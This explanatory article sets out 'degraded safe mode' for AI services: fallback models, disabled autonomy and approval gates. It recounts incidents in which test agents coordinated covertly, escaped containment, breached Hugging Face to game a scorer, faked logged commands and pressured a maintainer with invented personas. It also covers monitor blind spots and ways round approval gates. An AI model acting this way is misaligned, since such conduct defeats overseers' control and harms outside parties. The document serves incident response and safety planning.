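# Degraded safe mode for AI services: weaker models, disabled autonomy and human approval in an emergency

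## What a degraded safe mode is

A degraded safe mode is a planned, temporary state in which an AI service keeps running with less capability and less freedom than usual. A provider would enter it in an emergency, for instance when a model has started to act against its developer's intentions, or when attackers have found a way past its safeguards and nobody yet knows the extent of the damage. In this mode, the provider replaces the suspect model with a weaker one, disables the functions that let a model work on its own for long stretches, and requires a person to approve any action with serious consequences before it takes effect.

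A degraded safe mode is a middle option between carrying on as usual and switching everything off. A shop might use an AI system to read complaints, look up orders and issue refunds through the night. After a total shutdown, its customers would get an error message. In safe mode, an older model would still read the complaints and draft replies, but only when a member of staff asked it to, and the shop would issue no refund until that person approved it. The service would continue, though it would be slower and probably worse.

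The suspect model is the one whose behaviour or capability caused the emergency, and the fallback model is the weaker or older one that stands in for it. The suspect model will often be a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time. It may have shown misalignment, a tendency to pursue aims or take actions that its developers and users did not intend, or it may be doing exactly what a malicious user asks. Safe mode governs inference, the running of a trained model to produce output. It does not cover training or the release of new models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, paused general releases and delayed a training run in late November 2026. The models already in use kept running.

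The restriction on autonomy mostly concerns agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps with little human direction. These tools let them run code, browse the web, send messages and change records in other systems. A provider can remove these tools, cut the reasoning budget, or both. The reasoning budget limits how much text a model may generate for itself before it answers or acts. Researchers gauge how much a model can do alone by its time horizon. This is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

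Human approval applies to consequential actions, which are those that are hard to undo, affect outsiders, move money or change permissions. An approval gate holds such an action until a named person accepts or rejects it. A sound gate fails closed, meaning it refuses the action when the control breaks or nobody answers.

A provider that applied only one of the three measures (a weaker model, disabled autonomy or human approval) would leave a gap. A weaker model that still holds a shop's payment credentials can still send wrong refunds, and may send more of them because it is less competent. A strong model without tools can still explain to a user how to break into a network.

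### Who can impose which restriction

Most people reach a hosted model, one that runs on servers a company controls, through several firms. The developer trains the model and holds its weights, the numerical parameters that make it up. A cloud company owns data centres. It may rent computing power to the developer, or sell access to the model through its own service, as Amazon does with Bedrock, Google with Vertex AI and Microsoft with Foundry. Another company builds a product on the model. It writes the instructions, connects databases and tools, and sends each request through an API, the interface one program uses to call another. The end user sees only the product. One firm can fill several of these roles, as Anthropic does when it sells its own chat and coding applications.

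| | Weaker model | No autonomous work | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can replace or withdraw the model on its own service; needs its cloud partners elsewhere | Can refuse tool use and long runs on its own service | Only in agent products that it runs itself |
| Cloud company | Can withdraw a model that it hosts | Can cut off computing power | Only in agent products that it runs itself |
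| Company building on the model | Can call a different model | Can switch off agent features in its product | Can hold any action that passes through its systems |
| End user | Can pick a weaker model where the product offers one | Can leave agent features off | Can accept or reject what the product shows |

Replacing a model from the top of this chain is harder than it sounds. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, smaller automated systems that flag risky requests or outputs while the main model runs. It also offered an optional fallback, in which the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers requests that a classifier blocks. According to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), the automatic version ran on Anthropic's own API and on its Claude Platform on AWS, but customers on Bedrock, Vertex AI or Foundry had to build the switch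 into their own software. Even on Anthropic's API, customers could not turn it on for a whole account. Every request had to include the instruction, and retry buttons and sub-agents (helpers that a main agent launches) often build their own requests without it. When one agent in a session fell back, the others stayed on Fable 5. The documentation for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing tool, also lists Bedrock, Vertex and Azure as places where the setting has no effect.

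End users can also control model switching. It is on by default in Anthropic's own applications, but Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains how to turn it off. With it off, a blocked request pauses the conversation.

These arrangements apply to single requests. In an emergency, a developer can also withdraw a model altogether, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026 under a US government order. Its other models stayed available, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026). Withdrawal is still a shutdown for any customer whose software names that model and no substitute. Service also returned in stages down the supply chain. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic gave a date for its own services and promised the three cloud platforms access "as quickly as possible".

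Human approval is mostly controlled by the companies that build products on a model. When a model makes a payment, it writes a request that other software carries out, and that software usually belongs to the company that built the product. A model developer could therefore declare a safe mode and have no way to require human approval for refunds issued by its customers. Existing tools for halting agents are also mostly controlled by the companies that run them. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator stop a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. The tool then blocks the credentials that the agent needs. Such a control is a kill switch, built to disable a function quickly in an emergency. Many kill switches are feature flags, which are settings that turn a software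 function on or off without a release of new code.

Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A safe mode therefore applies only on hosts that choose to adopt it.

### Where the idea comes from

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adapts cybersecurity's incident-response routines to dangerous AI models that are already in use. Little public work on that problem existed at the time. The paper describes four stages (preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up) and five kinds of restriction. A developer can restrict particular users, limit how often people use the model, limit its capabilities or features, prohibit certain uses, or shut it down.

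The paper already includes two of the safe mode's restrictions. Its autonomy limits would let a model answer queries but stop it from executing tasks or setting itself new sub-goals, and its tool-use limits would keep the model from browsing or calling other software. The paper also includes a weaker model as a fallback. In its example, a developer finds that someone has used its model to design a dangerous pathogen. The developer decides at an emergency meeting to reserve the model for a list of safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous generation until engineers have dealt with the flaw. The paper does not include human approval of single actions. The people in its scheme are staff who decide on a correction or operators who take over a job from the model.

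O'Brien and colleagues listed several fallback options: access for listed customers only, an earlier model, conventional software, and human operators. The developer and customer were to choose before any emergency and write the choice into their contract. One of the paper's invented scenarios shows how an earlier model can be the wrong choice. A user asks a model with internet access to develop an antiviral, and the model hijacks requests meant for other copies of itself to get more computing power. An automatic limit cuts off all but a few essential users, who still get unrelated answers to about 15% of their requests. The staff shut the model down entirely and refuse to bring back any earlier model until they know whether it could do the same thing. This is sensible, since successive models from one developer may well share the fault. The paper left open who should have the authority to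 act and what a company should do about a risk that it cannot fix for a long time. It excluded open-weight models, for which its restrictions are largely unenforceable.

*Safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposes that regulators require AI providers to build and test fallback systems, much as hospitals must have backup power. Its author had spent about fifteen hours on the idea and was not confident in it. The post was a response to an incident in which GPT-4 began to produce nonsense and OpenAI took seven hours to fix it.

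In the post's worked example, a company uses GPT-5 to watch for attacks on its network. OpenAI receives credible reports that copies of GPT-5 are colluding to launch a cyberattack, so nobody can trust the model to defend against one. OpenAI notifies the affected customers and immediately routes their cyber-defence calls to GPT-4, rewriting the prompts in a format that suits the older model. It also lowers the threshold for treating a request as an attempt to break the safeguards. The customer puts human security experts on call to monitor the network alongside GPT-4. Depending on the threat, OpenAI may also reroute other GPT-5 traffic. It restores GPT-5 once engineers have analysed and fixed the problem. Both companies have tested all these steps in advance.

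The experts in this example watch the older model but do not approve each of its actions. The full mode includes approval gates, so it requires more from people than either proposal did.

One suggested first answer to what should take over is "weaker and trustworthy AI systems", but there are reasons to doubt it. Weaker models may be vulnerable to the same attack as the strong one. If developers have been releasing possibly misaligned models for five years, the last fully trusted model may be several generations old, and performance would collapse after switching to it. Narrow systems built for one job, or software without AI, might work better. A control system that cannot wait even seconds needs its substitute already loaded on idle chips, which somebody must pay for.

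Falling back to people is also difficult, because their skills decay when a machine does the work. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses chemical plants as its example and argues that people should have to prove they can still run a system while its AI layer is degraded or untrusted.

By late 2026, providers were using parts of degraded safe mode in ordinary operation. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that send high-risk traffic from the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2, and Anthropic's fallback from Fable 5 works on the same principle. Anthropic's checks apply to single requests. When OpenAI wrote the page, its checks worked at the account level, and affected users could regain the stronger model by joining a trusted access programme. No provider has publicly described combining all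 three restrictions in one tested package.

### The case for it and the main doubt

Operators hesitate to shut down a service that people depend on because of the losses this would cause. *Safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI* describes hypothetical AI systems that watch for card fraud, control medication doses and coordinate food supplies, where a sudden stop could lose millions of dollars or kill people. O'Brien and colleagues add that the developer could lose revenue and reputation, breach contracts, and see customers move to a less cautious competitor. A response that causes smaller losses should come sooner, on weaker evidence.

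An operator with a safe mode should act sooner than one who can only shut down, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Let *H* be the harm if the emergency is real and nobody acts, *S* the harm a shutdown itself causes, *D* the harm safe mode itself causes, *c* the share of *H* that safe mode prevents, and *p* the probability that the emergency is real. Assume that a shutdown prevents all of *H*. Shutting down is better than carrying on when *p* is above *S*/*H*, and safe mode is better than carrying on when *p* is above *D*/(*cH*). With *H* = 1,000, *S* = 100, *D* = 20 and *c* = 0.6, an operator who can only shut down should wait until the emergency is 10% likely. An operator with a safe mode should enter it at about 3.3% and move to a full shutdown at 20%.

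The gap widens if the operator bears only part of the harm. The LessWrong post argues for regulation on the grounds that society bears most of the cost of a catastrophe while the developer keeps most of the profit from staying online. If the operator in the example bears a tenth of the harm, it will not shut down unless the harm is certain, but it will enter safe mode when the probability of harm reaches 33%.

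Safe mode is the best choice at some level of risk only if *c* exceeds *D*/*S*, which is 20% with these figures. Suppose the operator believes containment is 60% when it is really 10%. At a 15% chance of a real emergency, it chooses safe mode, expecting a loss of 80 against 100 for a shutdown. The true expected loss is 155, which is worse than the shutdown and slightly worse than doing nothing. This example illustrates the main doubt about safe mode, which is that a half-measure can reassure people enough to delay the measure that would have worked.

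In the worst emergencies, *c* may be low. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, warns that containment may be ineffective if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. If a model has copied its weights to an outside server, changing the model behind the official service does not affect that copy. The study also found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, so an operator would have little outside guidance on when to abandon safe mode and shut down.

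The LessWrong author conceded much of this, writing that the proposal mainly helps while AI systems run on servers that people control. The author also thought the fallback would be useful after some systems had escaped that control. If hospitals and food suppliers can already run on the fallback, a government or cloud company can switch off a whole data centre with far less harm to bystanders.

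## Which dangers a safe mode can contain and which it cannot

Before relying on a safe mode, a provider has to find out whether the danger passes through anything the provider controls. The provider can change the model on the servers that answer requests, remove autonomy in the software that gives the model its tools and keeps it running, and hold an action for approval at the point where another system would carry it out. A danger that passes through none of these places will continue despite the safe mode.

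The table applies this test to eight dangers. The entries are judgements based on how each restriction works.

| Danger | Weaker model | No autonomous work | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newest model misbehaves through hosted agents | Strong: the suspect model stops receiving requests | Strong: the model loses the tools it acted through | Strong for actions that meet a gate; advice in plain text passes |
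| Several model generations share a bad trait | Weak: the fallback may have the trait too | Strong: it works whichever model is running | Partial: it works for any model, if reviewers recognise the harm |
| People misuse the model | Partial: they get less help, but can go elsewhere | Partial: it stops automated attacks, but the model still answers questions | Weak: the approver may be the attacker |
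| Copies run outside the provider's control | None: whoever holds the copy chooses the model | None: whoever holds the copy supplies the tools | None over the copy; a target can still hold requests to its own systems |
| Models misbehave in the developer's own training and tests | None if the mode covers only products; swapping the model defeats the test | Strong if the mode extends to these systems, though it halts many tests | Partial: the gate must stand where agents cannot get round it |
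| Effects are already in place, such as planted code or scheduled jobs | None: they run without the model | Weak: it prevents new ones and leaves the old | Weak: it catches only jobs that must pass a gate when they run |
| A model deceives or persuades its approvers | Partial: a weaker model is probably less convincing | Strong: fewer actions depend on a reviewer's judgement | Weak: the gate is what the model defeats |
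| People slowly lose skill through dependence on AI | Weak: they go on leaning on a model | Partial: people do more of the work, if the mode runs often | Weak: approving a task gives little practice in doing it |

### Dangers that pass through the hosted service

Safe mode works best against a new model that misbehaves while working as an agent on the provider's own servers. The provider can send the next request to the fallback model, and the suspect model cannot act once nothing calls it. An agent halfway through a long task may still carry on unless the provider also ends its session. The fallback model may also pick up where the suspect model stopped and treat its notes and plans as instructions. A provider can prevent this by starting the fallback with a clean history, but users then lose their place in the work.

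Switching to an older model helps much less if several generations share the fault. Developers reuse data and methods, and traits can pass from one model to another in training, so the older model may have the same fault. Disabling autonomy and requiring human approval do not depend on which model is running. An agent that has no means of sending messages cannot send harmful ones, however old its flaw is. Until the provider knows how old the fault is, it should rely on these two restrictions and expect little from switching models.

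People who misuse a hosted model also go through the provider's servers, so switching to a weaker model gives them less help. Requiring human approval helps only if someone other than the person misusing the model does the approving, such as a bank that checks an unusual transfer. Providers can also act against individual accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic banned and reported accounts whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development. Restricting every customer makes sense mainly when the provider cannot tell which accounts are involved, for instance because a new way around the safeguards has spread.

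Anthropic could ban those accounts because it runs Claude itself. The developer of an open-weight model sees little of what users do with their copies, and users can remove the safety training. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on such models are "effectively meaningless". A developer whose weights are stolen is in the same position from the day of the theft, possibly with a stronger model than any it has published.

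A model might also copy itself. Somani and colleagues list autonomous replication among the warning signs researchers have identified in advanced models, and they urge governments to strengthen the protection of weights. That protection has to be in place before the emergency. Once a model has copied itself, only its targets can defend against it. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that monitors agents, advises organizations to control their own agents and keep other people's out of their systems. A bank, for example, can hold large transfers for approval without knowing which model initiated them.

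### The Hugging Face incident

Developers also train and test models on systems that no customer sees. A safe mode written for the public product does not cover those systems, although the strongest models run there first, often with fewer safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it was plausible that agents used inside these companies could start a small "rogue deployment", running on their own without any person knowing, and that they had a reason to do so.

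An incident in July 2026 shows how much this gap matters. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that it had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, and a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to leave messages for one another and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

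METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the unapproved message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of the prototype, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol. Most had received tasks that were impossible to complete as set, and they were looking for a way to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would check how they had reached their answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check.

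Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned other activity, inside its own research systems. Staff connected the two the next day. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the company had shut down the workloads of the prototype's model family and locked its weights by 23 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference for the prototype and the models derived from it.

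A safe mode that began with the alert would have come six days too late to protect Hugging Face. It could have limited the damage inside OpenAI, where agents gained administrator access to a research cluster on the day of the alert. OpenAI missed several earlier warning signs and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call traced the activity to the cyber test and advised that the run did not need to stop.

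If OpenAI had imposed a safe mode on its test systems at one of those earlier points, switching to a weaker model would have helped least. The obvious substitute for the prototype was GPT-5.6 Sol, and one Sol agent repeated the break-in on another Hugging Face server. The 5% share does not show that Sol was less likely to join, because the figure also depends on how many agents of each model OpenAI launched. Switching to a weaker model would also have defeated the purpose of testing the strongest model's abilities.

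Limits on autonomy would have mattered more. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board, and it had given some agents far larger budgets than its customers can buy. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. A fixed cap on effort would have left agents less time to look for illegitimate ways out of a hopeless task. But this evidence is a correlation from one test, and harder tasks also lead to longer reasoning, so it does not establish how much a cap would have prevented.

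Human approval could have worked if a person had reviewed the agents' first connection to an outside company. Hugging Face later counted more than 17,000 recorded events in the attackers' log, which would take a reviewer 283 hours to go through at one minute each, but a reviewer who refused that first connection would never have had to see the rest. A harder problem is that the agents reached the internet by exploiting flaws in the software meant to contain them, and they might have got round an approval gate in that software the same way. The gate would have had to run on a separate system with separate credentials.

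OpenAI already had much of this protection in its products. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test can fall more than 100-fold when they run with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. It also reports that OpenAI's auto-review system, in which another model checks risky actions before they run, would have flagged many of the dangerous ones. OpenAI produced these results itself, after the fact, knowing what to look for. A hundredfold reduction may also be too small for a large group of agents. If it applied to the 700 attackers, about seven would remain, and in July a single agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others.

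Developers cannot apply product safeguards to every test, because they need to know what a model can do without them. Tests without safeguards have to rely on isolation and monitoring. OpenAI had been reading the private reasoning text of many models in training, but not in this evaluation. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The July case was not the only one. *What Also Happened*, a newsletter post by thezvi, quotes a company statement that OpenAI has notified dozens of third parties about misaligned activity. The post also describes another escape from a test environment on 20 September.

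Restrictions on hosted models also hindered the people who were cleaning up. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its staff first took the attackers' log to leading commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. A safe mode that lowers the threshold for refusing cyber requests would cause more of these refusals during an emergency, without affecting attackers who have their own copy of a model. The provider can reduce this problem by approving responders beforehand, and responders can keep a tested model of their own.

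### What stays behind when the model stops

On 19 July agents running a different internal OpenAI model, in a separate test, found material that the earlier activity had left in a storage area and used it to regain administrator access. This model had taken no part in planting the material, so withdrawing the original model would not have prevented the second compromise. The response on 20 July consisted mostly of finding and removing what agents had left behind. According to OpenAI, staff deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

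Switching to a safe mode does not disable the jobs, accounts and code that a suspect model has already created, so the operator has to list them and suspend them separately. If a shop's suspect model has scheduled a batch of refunds for next month, the payment system will send them on the day, even if an older model is answering the customers by then. An approval gate catches the refunds only if it checks payments when they are sent, not when they are entered. Operators can reduce this work in advance. Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular recommends in IT Brew that agents receive credentials that expire after a set time, so that some of what an agent leaves behind stops working by itself.

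### When the people are the weak point

Human approval works only if the reviewer can see what the agent will actually do. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases that combine overreach with deception. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. Providers therefore have reason to keep automated monitoring running alongside human review in safe mode.

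In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, a July agent had made the log show one command while a different one ran. The instances METR found were small tests aimed at the automated scorer, not at people, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. A reviewer who relies on the agent's own log may therefore approve a different action from the one that will run. The approval gate should get its description of the action from the system that will carry it out.

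The gate also has to verify who gave the approval. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face because it judged that this was not its task. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and went ahead. Software that accepts any message marked as approved would have made the same mistake. A model can also persuade a legitimate approver with good arguments, which identity checks won't prevent. Removing an agent's tools is safer against persuasion than asking a person to judge its requests.

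People lose skills over years, and by the time an emergency exposes the loss, it is too late for a temporary safe mode to repair it. An operator that wants the mode to help must run it regularly in quiet periods, for instance by having staff work for three days without agents and timing how long they take to get routine tasks under control. Some of this practice has to take place without any AI, because staff who still receive drafts and summaries from the weaker model have not shown that they can manage alone.

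### False assurance and time for diagnosis

Critics of partial measures can point to OpenAI's response in early July to an earlier stage of the same activity. On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and over two days blocked the weaknesses they knew of. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents were on the internet again. The staff had repaired the software, but the models kept the same tendencies and much of the same freedom. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not then understand the significance of the agents' message board.

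This was not a safe mode, but a safe mode could fail in the same way. After the provider restricts the service, alerts may stop and people may conclude that the danger has passed, but a lack of alerts is only weak evidence of that. Axios reports a trial in which Anthropic ran its automated monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor missed 20 of them every time and caught only eight every time. Suppose an operator thinks a hidden attack is equally likely to be continuing or to have ended. If ten checks by such a monitor find nothing, the probability that the attack is continuing falls only from 50% to about 33%. More checks by the same monitor would probably add little, because it consistently misses some kinds of attack. These figures are only a guide, since real attacks may be easier or harder to spot than the simulated ones.

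Still, a safe mode gives the operator time to find out what is wrong, which is better than carrying on as usual if that is what the operator would otherwise have done. On 20 July, for example, OpenAI had evidence that its models had taken part in an attack, but it did not yet know how likely they were to do such things with the product safeguards switched on. Limiting GPT-5.6 Sol's long agent runs for customers until OpenAI had measured this would have been a reasonable precaution, and the later measurement would have given it a reason to lift the limit.

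The time gained by a safe mode is of little use without a trustworthy way to diagnose the problem. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of free computing credits, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol read transcripts that were too long for people to read. They wrote that an investigation of this size would have been infeasible in that time without AI. But they could not rule out that Sol had misled them, since it had cooperated with other agents in conduct it had recognized as out of bounds. A provider that withdraws its best model for everyone therefore loses its fastest means of analysis, while keeping the model for the investigation means relying on the system under investigation. The sensible course is to keep the suspect model in isolation, compare its analysis with that of an unrelated model, and have people check a sample.

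For a safe mode to buy time, the harm must also stop growing while the investigators work. In July the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. A safe mode therefore buys time when the model is hosted and the restrictions intercept its actions. It does not buy time against stolen copies, or against planted code until someone has removed it. In those cases the provider should say that the mode does not contain the danger, and immediately start searching for the copies or code and warning possible targets.

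### What an operator must know first

The operator needs a full inventory of where the suspect model and its descendants run, including test systems, and it is easy to miss one. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the prototype's whole family by 23 July, but then found another, little-used version running and stopped it on 29 July.

An operator also needs to know how far back to look for leftovers. The first message that OpenAI found on an agents' message board dates from 12 May, 68 days before the alert of 19 July. An operator that keeps detailed logs for only a month could not have traced such activity to its beginning, or established whether the fallback model was already in use or in training by then. If it was, the operator cannot assume that the fallback is clean.

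A safe mode can work only if the weights are secure. In July OpenAI moved the remaining copies of the prototype's family into restricted storage and began changing their encryption keys. A provider that cannot show it still has sole possession of its weights should plan for copies it cannot restrict.

Somebody must also have the authority to act. IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's head of technology should switch off an AI system embedded in business software. Two days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress. It would require companies that develop the most powerful systems to maintain a working way to stop them. Even if a developer stopped its system, customers would still have to cancel any jobs their agents had already scheduled.

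## Choosing the model that keeps running

Once a provider knows where the suspect model runs, it needs a replacement. The previous generation is the obvious candidate because customers know it and the provider can still serve it, but whether it is suitable depends on what went wrong. If people are misusing the suspect model, the provider wants a substitute that can do less harm and that attackers cannot easily trick. If the suspect model is misaligned, the most important requirement is that the substitute does not have the same fault.

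Six criteria cover both kinds of emergency. A jailbreak, in the table, is a technique that gets a model past its safeguards.

| Criterion | How to check it | What counts against a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak to repeat what caused the alarm | Give it the same task, with current tools and a generous budget | It succeeds |
| Wide use without the same failure | Count comparable sessions and search their logs | A similar incident that nobody has explained |
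| Low measured rate of unauthorised action | Run the same agent tests on it and on the suspect model | A rate close to the suspect's |
| Separate descent | Read the training records for shared starting points and for data the suspect produced | The suspect or a close relative supplied its training data |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Attack it with current techniques, including any that worked on the suspect | Old techniques still work |
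| Unaltered weights | Compare a digital fingerprint of the files with one taken at release | The fingerprints differ |

Most of these checks take too long to leave until an emergency. Only the first has to wait until then, because nobody knows beforehand which task will trigger the alarm.

### Whether the weaker model still has the dangerous ability

The first criterion requires comparing models on the dangerous ability itself, since a model with a lower general ranking can still keep up in a particular field. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that biology requests blocked on Fable 5 go to Claude Opus 5 because that model is less capable in biology and can give a malicious user less help.

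The check can also show that weaker models have the same capability, as it did after the US government's June 2026 order against Fable 5. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic tried the same problems on less capable models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

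Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to its strongest models. It had a commercial interest in that conclusion, although it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. If the reported behaviour had been a serious danger, a safe mode that switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 would therefore not have reduced it. But anyone with access to one of the other models already had the same ability, so the emergency was smaller than it looked.

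Older models also have a good deal of general hacking ability. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports success rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 52.4% for GPT-5.4 on expert-level cyber tasks from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government. A provider that switched from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.4 would keep nearly three quarters of the measured ability. The drop is similar between Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 68.6%, and its Opus 4.7, which scored 48.6%.

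Falling back one model generation is sometimes enough to remove a dangerous capability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to gain administrative control of its research systems without human help. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the previous generation, failed every time, even though a setup error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first.

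That is good evidence for Sol as a fallback when the alarm concerns attacks of this kind, but only for Sol working alone. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats, including that a bigger budget, better agent software or a human guiding the model could improve results. Sol has some success in easier tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found that Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges (Astra solved 63%), 15% of the medium ones (Astra 30%) and 17% of the hard ones (Astra 39%).

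AISI has shown that raising the cap on computing power changes both the measured ability of agents and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve. For any older model, a test from release day therefore understates what it can do with this year's tools. A provider should repeat the test with the software its customers now use, or restrict the fallback model to the tools and budget of the original test.

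### What a clean record proves

A model that has served many people without the failure in question has evidence in its favour, and the strength of that evidence is easy to calculate. Suppose that every session has the same small probability *p* of an incident, independently of the others. The chance of *n* sessions without an incident is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the incident rate. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no incidents in *n* sessions would be less than 5%.

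After 10,000 clean sessions, the bound is 0.03%, or one incident in about 3,300 sessions. After a million, it is 0.0003%, or one in about 333,000. Whether that is low enough depends on traffic. A service with a million sessions a day could still see up to 300 incidents daily if its model has a record of 10,000 clean sessions, and up to three if the record is a million.

The calculation covers only incidents that somebody would have noticed. If monitoring catches half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. If it never catches a certain kind, no number of clean sessions gives any evidence of how often that kind occurs.

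Misbehaviour that occurs only after a rare trigger is even harder to rule out. Suppose a model misbehaves every time a trigger occurs, and the trigger occurs in one session in 10 million. A million sessions would have about a 90% chance of never including the trigger, so the model would probably have a clean record. The bound of three in a million is correct for those sessions, since the average rate is one in 10 million. It is unreliable as a forecast because the emergency may change how often the trigger appears. The trigger might be a date, a phrase known to an attacker, or the news that the developer has withdrawn its newest model. In the last case, a trigger that was absent from the record could appear in every session on the first day of safe mode.

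Attackers can plant such triggers by slipping chosen text into training data. Work by AISI with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that this may be easier than researchers previously believed. A provider is more likely to find a trigger if it tests the fallback under emergency conditions, with changed dates, unusual traffic and prompts that mention the withdrawal, but it cannot test every possible phrase. In its documentation for Astra, OpenAI warns more generally that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

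### How often models exceed their instructions

Tests designed to provoke unauthorised action reveal more per session than ordinary use does. AISI has produced two useful comparisons, the first by accident. In July 2026, it was comparing an old simulated network with a new one in 122 runs across seven models. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents live internet access to download tools. OpenAI notes that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet.

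According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of these runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

Mythos 5 had more runs than any other single model, so the fair comparison is the share of each model's runs that included such actions. Sol's two actions came from one run out of 35, or about 3%, while Mythos 5 took such actions in nine runs out of 43, or 21%. The other five models took none in the remaining 44 runs, but by the 3/*n* rule their combined rate could still be almost 7%. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub that later agents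 found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules.

AISI then built a safer and more systematic test, described in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. Language models simulated the whole environment, so nothing the tested model did could reach a real system. The cyber classifiers were off again. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The first two percentages are consistent with 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs. If GPT-5.5 also had 48 runs, its zero attacks would still be consistent with a true rate of about 6%, roughly the same as Sol's measured rate.

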